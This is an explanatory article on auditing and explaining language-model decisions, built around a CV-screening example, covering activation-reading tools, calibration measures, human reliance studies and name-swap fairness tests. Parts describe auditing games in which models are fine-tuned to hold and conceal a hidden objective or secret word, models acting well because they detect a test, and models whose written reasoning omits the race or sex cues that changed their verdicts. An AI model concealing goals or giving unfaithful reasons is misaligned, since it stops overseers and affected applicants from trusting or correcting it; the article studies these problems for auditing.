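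In one such case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had identified where the name came from.

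### Audits of models with hidden quirks

This result is surprising because the same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games. In an auditing game, researchers fine-tune a model to have a quirk, such as a hidden objective or a secret word, and to conceal it. An auditor then tries to find the quirk with or without a tool, and the tool's value is how much it helps the auditor succeed.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those games are easier because fine-tuning a model for one narrow quirk tends to leave traces unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the conversation, and "moon" will stand out. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The names "max" and "min" were both there, and the predictor had to determine whether they affected the behaviour.

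The payroll applicant's case looks more like the second kind, because the gap appears in her CV. A tool's success in auditing games is therefore weak evidence that it can explain her rejection. That success might be more relevant if the employer had fine-tuned the model on a few thousand old decisions and the model had learned an odd preference from them, although results in auditing games also vary with how researchers trained the quirk.

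The CHIVE result is also limited, since the predictors could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this rule because anyone who could make the edit could observe its effect instead of predicting it. The rule excludes steering and patching, so the result is not evidence against those methods. It is also unclear how well any tool could have done, because some effects may be unpredictable without testing the edit.

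An employer is under no such restriction and would do better to edit the CV and count how often the decision changes. Tools that read activations would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as for finding out whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test, but nobody can check the tools' results in those cases. Failure on questions with known answers suggests that the tools may also fail on these harder ones, but doesn't prove it.

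Defenders of the tools could reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. The best example is that descriptions of Claude's activations led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data behind its unexpected replies in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a plain description of that behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the right cause first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 had it among its first three guesses in 6 of 10. In three other published cases, both models did so in at least 8 of 10 attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions given to the models knew the answers, which may have helped, and four cases aren't many. But if a capable model can list the likely causes of a strange behaviour for a few cents, most of the cost is in finding out which one is right.

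### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, their own past conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about what an edit would change. Both got much better at this on new conversations, including some from a different source, and came close to Opus 4.8 reading the same text. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training.

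Earlier training of this kind, such as Hase and Potts's, barely generalized beyond planted cues. The larger Qwen model also learned from investigations it ran on itself, so the method doesn't require a more capable investigator.

The gains were uneven, however. When a user's stated opinion had changed the trained larger model's answer, the model reported this influence only 11% of the time. It ranked the cases fairly well but almost always answered no.

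There was also no sign that the models were introspecting. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen was trained on, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models seem to have learned facts about how a particular model behaves, which another model can learn equally well.

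Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers (small language models) predict the effects of edits, but they made strong readers' predictions worse because they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. A hiring manager reading such an explanation could not detect the errors unless she or someone else tested the edits.

### Which test could refute which explanation

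Each kind of explanation implies a claim that an auditor can try to disprove. When the model samples its answers, every comparison below is between rates over many runs.

| Explanation | What it claims | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words or sentences | The output depended on them | Delete them, then delete equally long random passages. The claim fails if the effects are similar. |
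| A passage said to be enough for the verdict | The rest hardly mattered | Keep only that passage, then keep only random passages of the same length. The claim fails if the verdict changes, and has no support if random passages do as well. |
| Numerical attribution scores | They predict the effect of other deletions | Delete new combinations of sentences and compare the predicted and measured changes. |
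| A heat map or a named feature | It reflects what the model learned | Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. The claim fails if the result looks the same. |
| A reason written after the answer | The stated factor affected the verdict | Change that factor in the CV. The claim fails if the verdict rate stays the same. |
| A chain of thought | The written steps led to the answer, and nothing important is missing | Alter a step and let the model continue. For omissions, plant a hint or move the applicant in the list, and see whether the chain mentions what changed the answer. |
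| A probe, feature or description of an activation | The model uses this information | Remove or change it inside the network, and make an equally large change in a random direction for comparison. |
| An attribution graph | The model combines these features in this way | Suppress or swap a feature in the original model and check the predicted new output. |
| Influential training examples | The model learned the behaviour from them | Retrain without them, and again without a random group of the same size. |
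| "You would have got an interview without the gap" | This edit changes the verdict | Make the edit. |

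## Uncertainty in explanations and in the people who read them

The hiring manager reads "reject" and a sentence about payroll software. The model's confidence in that verdict may have been near 100% or close to 50%. If it was low, the cause could be a vague CV or a gap in what the model learned in training. A second run might produce the same verdict with a different reason. The sentence may also leave the manager more confident in the verdict than the model was. The model's uncertainty, its cause, the stability of the reason and the effect on the manager's confidence each need their own measurement, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

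### When 90% means 75%

In an invented example, the tool attaches "90% confident" to 100 verdicts, and a panel of experienced recruiters later agrees with 75 of them. The tool is overconfident by 15 points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps over all levels of confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The formula sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence. For each group $B_m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If the tool also gave 100 verdicts at 60% and the panel agreed with 58, the gap for that group would be 2 points and the ECE would be 8.5 points.

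The employer needs the panel because its ordinary records eventually show whether the people it hired were good clerks, but hardly ever whether the people it rejected would have been.

A low ECE is also easy to get without being useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a system that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Its ECE is perfect, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check. The Brier score gives it no such credit:

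$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

$c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and the system that always reports 50% gets 0.25. Its AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Another of their simulated systems based its confidence on how hard each question was, regardless of the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than many real methods achieve. For the payroll application, such a system would report the same confidence whether the verdict was "reject" or "interview". Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 language models. Most gave steady scores when only the wording changed, but were poor at giving different scores to answers with different meanings.

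### Counting meanings instead of wordings

If the model answers immediately and the provider reveals probabilities, the probability of "reject" is the obvious measure of confidence. It is less useful after a chain of thought, because the reasoning has often already stated the verdict and the final word only repeats it. It is also less useful for free text, where the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

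Semantic entropy deals with both problems. The user runs the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest version:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

$p(c)$ is the share of runs whose answer has meaning $c$. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2023, treated two answers as having the same meaning if a classifier judged that each implied the other. Suppose ten runs on one CV give "reject" five times, "decline" three times and "not a fit for this role" twice. The entropy over wordings is about 1.5 bits, which suggests the model is very unsure, but the entropy over meanings is zero because all three wordings mean the same thing. If two of the ten runs had recommended an interview instead, the entropy over meanings would be about 0.7 bits.

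The main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. For example, all ten runs may give the false answer that a payroll certificate has expired, and the entropy will then be zero. The method also takes ten runs instead of one, and software must be able to sort the answers by meaning, which is hard when the answer is a long program.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking for a percentage is cheaper. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, measured how well such percentages matched accuracy. These are some of their calibration errors, in percentage points, where "agreement" is the share of ten runs that gave the same answer:

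| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam questions, stated | 11.7 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| General exam questions, agreement | 7.5 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, stated | 39.1 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, agreement | 12.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| Repairing real software, stated | 50.1 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 10.9 |

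Whether a stated percentage is reliable therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. On both kinds of question, Claude's percentages were better calibrated than agreement across ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's were close to useless on the puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues improve on both by using the model's track record. Their system stores past tasks, the confidence the model stated on each, and whether the model was right. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often the model was right. It also shows the model some of this record, asks for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the calculated rate. On the puzzles, this reduced the error to between 2.9 and 7.1 points.

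The grades in the record need to come from outside the model. When the model graded its own past answers, the system did worse than with no grades, because the model misgraded the answers it had been confidently wrong about. A hiring tool would have few grades for "reject", again because the employer's records rarely show how rejected applicants would have done.

### What "probably" is worth

Most models express doubt in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tests those words by training a small network to imitate people's ratings of how confident hedged sentences sound, then applying it to models' answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-5 mini gets right about a fifth of the time, the calibration error of that model's ordinary wording was 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 34.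 The error was 29 for its stated percentages and 26 for a measure based on resampling answers and comparing their meanings. On an easier set of questions, though, the prompted hedges had a lower error (21) than the percentages (32).

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, and users could then learn how much confidence the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they measured the model's own confidence by how well the sentences containing it agreed with resampled answers. With GPT-5, a hedge's average confidence on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions to within 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the error grew to 0.26 on other tasks. Different hedges also had very similar average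 confidence.

The ranking of hedges, from least to most confident, looked fairly stable across tasks when Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 with those sentences and 0.39 without them. Whether that model hedges therefore carries more information than whether it uses "probably" or "possibly".

Even if an employer calculates a good probability separately and asks a language model only to put it into words, the words may not reflect it reliably. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. The models chose from seven phrases for how likely the event was and seven for how certain the prediction was. They generally chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again,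 but stronger phrases often didn't correspond to higher numbers, especially for certainty. Supplying the exact summary statistics didn't fix this. An employer with a reliable probability, such as 70%, should therefore print the number.

### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

Three papers from 2025 seem to disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than comparable models without that training, and that their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Forcing them to think even longer did not reliably improve calibration further, and they seldom stated a confidence below 55%.

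*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the opposite effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident climate scientists were in particular statements, its estimates were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. For statements about causes of cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), more reasoning made models more confident in their answers to questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning. Calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But these questions were chosen because the models always got them wrong, so any confidence counted as overconfidence, and the results can't show how more reasoning affects calibration overall.

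These findings can all be true. When a problem has steps to work through, writing them out gives a model a chance to correct a mistake. Nobody can work out step by step how confident a panel of scientists was, so on that task the extra text may only add arguments for the model's first guess. This explanation is a conjecture, and the findings come from models that are no longer new. If it is right, screening CVs is probably more like judging the scientists' confidence, and an employer shouldn't expect a longer chain of thought to make the model's stated confidence better calibrated.

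### Why the model is unsure

The manager can't decide what to do next from a low confidence score alone, because the right step depends on why confidence is low. If the CV never mentions software, she can ask the applicant about it. If the CV and the covering letter give different dates, she can ask which is right. If the model has no information about the applicant's certificate, she should look it up herself.

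Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind that last case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes the model more likely to decline. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

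The features can misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. According to the researchers, recognizing the name was enough to switch off the default, even though the model lacked the requested fact. The mechanism seems to treat recognition of a name as a sign that the model has the particular information someone asks for.

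For the payroll tool, the dangerous case would be a certificate or software package whose name appears often in the model's training data but about which the model has learned little. The model might state confidently that the certificate doesn't cover pensions. A completely unknown certificate could be safer, because the model would be more likely to decline to answer. However, these experiments tested one small model on direct questions about names. Nobody asks a screening model whether it recognises a certificate, and a model told to write "reject" or "interview" has no obvious way to decline.

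Other methods trace the model's uncertainty to parts of the prompt. CLUE, which Sun and colleagues developed for fact-checking, first finds passages in a claim and its evidence that agree or conflict and that affect the model's certainty. It then has the model describe how those passages raise or lower that certainty. For the payroll application, the result might be "the CV gives March as the end of her last job, but the covering letter gives June". An auditor can test this explanation by correcting one of the dates and checking whether the verdicts become more consistent.

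### One verdict, two reasons

In another invented case, the employer runs the model on the payroll application 20 times, and it answers "reject" in 19 runs. The written reason is her experience in 11 runs and her education in the other 9, including the single "interview" run, where it appears as a reservation. The verdict is more stable than the reason, with a semantic entropy of 0.29 bits compared with 0.99, where 1 bit is an even split between two options.

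An applicant who got one of these reasons by chance might spend a year on a course because her letter cited her education, even though an identical applicant might have got the other letter.

The split has at least two possible causes. Both factors may count against her, with the model mentioning whichever comes up first, in which case each letter is true but incomplete. Or neither may matter, and the model may be choosing between two things that recruiters commonly write. The employer can distinguish these explanations by editing the CV, but not by resampling. With only 20 runs, the employer also can't tell which reason the model gives more often.

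A stable reason isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could cite payroll software as the reason in all 20 runs even if the fourteen-month gap had caused every rejection.

Asking a model how confident it is in its explanation doesn't help much. When Tanneru and colleagues did so in 2023, the average stated confidence was 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recount. The 2023 study proposed measuring the variation between repeated explanations instead.

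### Error bars on attribution scores

Attribution scores also vary between runs if the method deletes random parts of the prompt. ContextCite fits a linear model using a few dozen of these shortened prompts. A different sample would give somewhat different weights, but the user sees only one number per sentence.

Bayesian versions report a range. They start from a prior assumption that each weight is probably near zero, and update it with every deletion. Let $y$ be the list of measured targets (for instance the log-probability of "reject"), and let $X$ be a table with one row for each version of the prompt and one column for each sentence, containing 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if not. Leaving aside the constant term, the result is:

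$$w\mid y\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat w,\ \sigma^2V\big),\qquad V=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad \hat w=VX^\top y$$

Here $\hat w$ is the best estimate of the weights, $\sigma^2$ is the size of the errors the linear model leaves, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The diagonal of $\sigma^2V$ gives the uncertainty of each weight. In 2021, Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which apply this approach to LIME and SHAP, with an extra weight for each deletion.

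In an example with invented margins, 32 deletions might give two sentences about the gap scores of 0.7 and 0.5, each with a margin of 0.4, so the employer could not tell which sentence mattered more. Four times as many deletions would roughly halve the margins. The method can also show the user when to stop.

The margin covers only the uncertainty from having tried few deletions. If the two sentences overlap, as they did in the earlier example, no pair of weights can describe the model's behaviour correctly. Trying more deletions then narrows the margin around a number that still misdescribes the effect of deleting one sentence. The margin also leaves out uncertainty about the network's parameters. A fuller Bayesian analysis would average over many networks that the same training data could have produced, which is impractical for a large language model.

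### A statistical guarantee for written reasons

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, treat an explanation as a set of important words from the question. They guarantee that the set will include a chosen share of the right words, which is stronger than giving a range.

The model first gives every word in a question $Q$ an importance score $s$ between 0 and 1. The method keeps the words that score at least $1-\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ keeps more words:

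$$C_\lambda(Q)=\{q\in Q: s(q)\ge 1-\lambda\}$$

Human annotators have marked the essential words, $E^*$, in $n$ other questions. The loss for each question is the share of those words that the set misses:

$$\ell=1-\frac{|E^*\cap C_\lambda(Q)|}{|E^*|}$$

The user chooses a tolerable average loss $\alpha$. The method then searches for the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average loss on the marked questions, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$, satisfies

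$$\hat R_n(\lambda)\le\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

With 200 marked questions and a tolerance of $\alpha = 20\%$, the average loss on those questions has to be 19.6% or less. The margin allows for the next question having the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new question is then at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are. If the scores are poor, the method keeps more words, and in the extreme it would keep the whole question and miss nothing. The size of the set is therefore as important as the guarantee. In tests on medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Li and Huai set the tolerance at 45% and 80%. With Gemini and a tolerance of 45%, the sets on one dataset averaged about three words, which is short enough to read, but they are only guaranteed to contain 55% of the marked words on average.

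The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the set for one patient may miss everything. The proof also assumes that the marked questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. An employer that collected its marked CVs in Britain and then recruited in India would lose the guarantee. Li and Huai have a version that still holds when a limited number of words are swapped for synonyms, but not when the pool of applicants changes.

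The most serious limitation is that the "right" words are the ones annotators considered essential, so the guarantee concerns agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If recruiters marked "no payroll software" but the model had relied on the applicant's college, an explanation citing the software could still satisfy the guarantee. The mathematics doesn't require human labels, though. Someone could define $E^*$ as the words whose deletion changes the model's verdict and run the deletion experiments on a few hundred CVs. That would take much more computing, but the guarantee would then be about the model.

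### How sure the reader becomes

A manager who reads an explanation estimates for herself how likely the verdict is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured such estimates in experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

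The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. For the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

The researchers then varied how the explanations opened ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long they were. Explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words), or limited to the answer and the opening phrase. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and opening phrase, a difference that could easily be due to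 chance.

The opening phrases worked better. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most weren't experts, so even when they rightly doubted the model's answer, they may not have known a better one.

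Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at what people do with an answer. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional assistant, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table gives the share of participants who went along with the assistant:

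| | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more whether or not the assistant was right, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. (The high numbers in the last column partly reflect the choice of questions, which most people get wrong on their own.)

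The best format depends on how often the assistant errs. In this experiment, people got 52.6% of questions right on average with sources alone, 51.5% with both sources and an explanation, and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both, 72% with an explanation alone, and 69% with sources alone. An employer can't choose sensibly between the formats without first measuring the assistant's accuracy.

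Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

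Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw fact-checking verdicts from a model and could open the evidence in the same window. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the model was correct or confident. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. People used the evidence less often when an explanation was available, but returned to it if the explanation seemed weak.

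The evidence is the CV, which the hiring manager already has. A tool could show her the CV's lines about software next to the claim that the applicant lacks software experience.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI's wrong answer. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 340 people mazes with four exits and a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 grids) but made no difference in the small and medium ones.

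Vasconcelos et al. explain this by how people weigh effort against benefit. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, and following a drawn line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less, so people check. On a small maze, they can solve the puzzle themselves about as easily as they can check the line. On this account, people accept bad advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth, not because explanations impress them.

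The most striking positive result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants, 20 in each group, answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those given explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The group with these explanations agreed with more of the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Explanations by human experts helped less, and showing the AI's probabilities did not improve accuracy. The groups are small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which looks like a copying mistake, so the evidence on error correction is less certain than it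 appears.

The same researchers got quite a different result with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. In a second experiment, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

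These results may differ because readers could check some explanations more easily than others with what they had in front of them. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, and a reader can see whether a drawn path crosses a wall. A participant who doesn't know the population of Brazil can't check a claim about it unless the explanation contradicts itself or comes with a source. The visual puzzles fit this account less well, since participants had the picture to check against, though matching a paragraph of text to a grid of shapes is hard. None of these studies varied how easy the explanations were to check across all the tasks, so this remains a hypothesis.

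On that view, "lacks experience with current payroll software" is a fairly good reason to show a manager because she can check it against the CV, while "not a strong fit for the team" is a bad one. But she can't check whether the reason affected the verdict, and these experiments didn't test whether readers can detect an unfaithful reason. Kim and colleagues say that their explanations argue for an answer and needn't describe how the model reached it.

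An employer could run a small version of these experiments on its own managers before relying on the tool. The managers would review a mix of CVs, including some where the recruiters' panel agreed with the tool and some where it disagreed. Some managers would see only the tool's verdict, while others would also see the reason for it. If seeing the reason makes managers overrule fewer of the wrong rejections, the employer would do better not to show them the reason.

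## Using explanations to find and reduce unfair treatment

A manager may find the sentence about payroll software equally convincing whether the rejected applicant is called David or Susan. The employer has to give the tool the same CV under both names to learn whether the name affected the decision. Courts have begun to consider such questions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

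### Gaps and flips

Suppose the employer takes $n$ CVs and runs the tool on each one twice, first with a man's name and pronouns and then with a woman's, leaving everything else alone. Let $b$ be the number of CVs that get an interview only under the man's name, and $c$ the number that get one only under the woman's. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{n}$$

The gap is the difference between the two interview rates, since a CV that gets the same answer both times adds equally to each. The flip rate is the share of CVs whose result changes with the name. These are invented results for two tools, each tested on 100 CVs:

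| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview under both names | 30 | 38 |
| Interview only under the man's name | 12 | 0 |
| Interview only under the woman's name | 12 | 6 |
| Interview under neither name | 46 | 56 |
| Interview rate, men's names | 42% | 38% |
| Interview rate, women's names | 42% | 44% |
| Gap | 0 points | −6 points |
| Flip rate | 24% | 6% |

Tool A gave 24 applicants a different answer when their name changed, 12 in favour of men and 12 in favour of women. These changes cancel out in the interview rates, so an audit that compared only those rates would pass the tool. Tool B changed far fewer decisions, but every change favoured women.

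The usual statistical check has the same blind spot. McNemar's test looks only at the flipped pairs and asks whether they lean one way:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If a tool favoured neither group, its value would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. Tool B's value is 4.2 and tool A's is 0.04.

Real models can behave like tool A. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-oss-120b 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The rates of favourable decisions for the two groups differed by 0.16 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the model made different decisions within 2,803 pairs (11.7%), favouring the Black name in 1,421 and the White name in 1,382.

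Some of those flips may have nothing to do with names. If a tool samples its answers and selects a CV for interview with probability $p$ under either name, two runs will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the payroll applicant, whose invented probability was 0.41, that is 48%. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token. They treated the answers as perfectly repeatable, though they may not quite have been. A safer test also runs each CV twice under the same name and compares that flip rate with the rate when the name changes.

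Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four fairly small models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. When GPT-4o-mini scored the CVs themselves, some race or sex groups scored consistently higher, and 5.6% of name swaps moved an applicant across a pass mark of 6 out of 10. When it scored only the assessment sentences from one of the four models, no group did detectably better, but 8.8% of name swaps moved an applicant across the pass mark.

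Most of that instability occurs even when the name stays the same. Of the cases where a new name changed the assessment's wording unusually strongly, 72 to 88% also changed that much when the researchers reran the same name with a different random seed. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models in ten fields and found similar evidence. Demographic changes flipped at most 4.7% of decisions in any field, within the paper's 5% allowance for noise, although the samples were small. A flip that would have happened anyway isn't discrimination, but an applicant still shouldn't lose an interview because of it. An employer could therefore run every CV twice, unchanged, and have a person review those whose assessments change.

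Name swaps compare identical CVs, which real men and women don't send. If a tool interviews 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the men may have had more payroll experience. Researchers therefore also compare people who were in fact equally suitable:

$$\text{gap}_y=\big|P(\text{interview}\mid \text{man},\,Y=y)-P(\text{interview}\mid \text{woman},\,Y=y)\big|$$

$Y$ is 1 for suitable applicants and 0 for unsuitable ones. A tool satisfies "equalized opportunity" if the gap is zero for suitable applicants, and "equalized odds" if it is also zero for unsuitable ones. Employers seldom have the records on rejected applicants needed to check either. Name swaps need no such records, but they miss unfairness caused by other details in a CV. If the tool penalizes career breaks and more women than men have them, changing the name will not reveal the unfairness.

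### What happened when the prompt named a real company

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that telling a model not to discriminate easily fails, although early tests had suggested it was a simple remedy. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs from information technology and tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with open weights (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal treatment.

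The instructions worked with a bare prompt, where gaps were about 2 points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's race gap rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The commercial models' gaps disappeared when they wrote brief reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps were 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White applicants or women over men.

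Removing names from the CVs would not have solved the problem. In another test, the CVs had no names but included one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal other things besides race.

None of this appeared in the models' written reasoning. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the commercial models' justifications. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 CVs where the decision flipped and found no mention of either attribute. In one pair, the model gave opposite assessments of the same twenty years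 of military and government IT experience, either of which would have satisfied a manager who saw only that one. It judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but counted the same background against him and rejected him when he was named Todd Baker.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations. For race and for sex, they calculated the difference between the average activations for two groups, using short synthetic scenarios instead of the CVs, and rescaled it into a direction $u_d$ of length 1. They also found the point $b_d$ halfway between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model read a CV, they moved every activation to the halfway point:

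$$h'=h-\sum_{d}\big(h\cdot u_d-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

This resembles ablation, except that ablation sets the position to zero. In early trials, ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero can be far from the values the network normally computes. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and token.

Gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, even when the only clue to race was the college. The edit also had costs, which the table shows using accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the average interview rate with the realistic prompt:

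| Model | MMLU before and after | Interview rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

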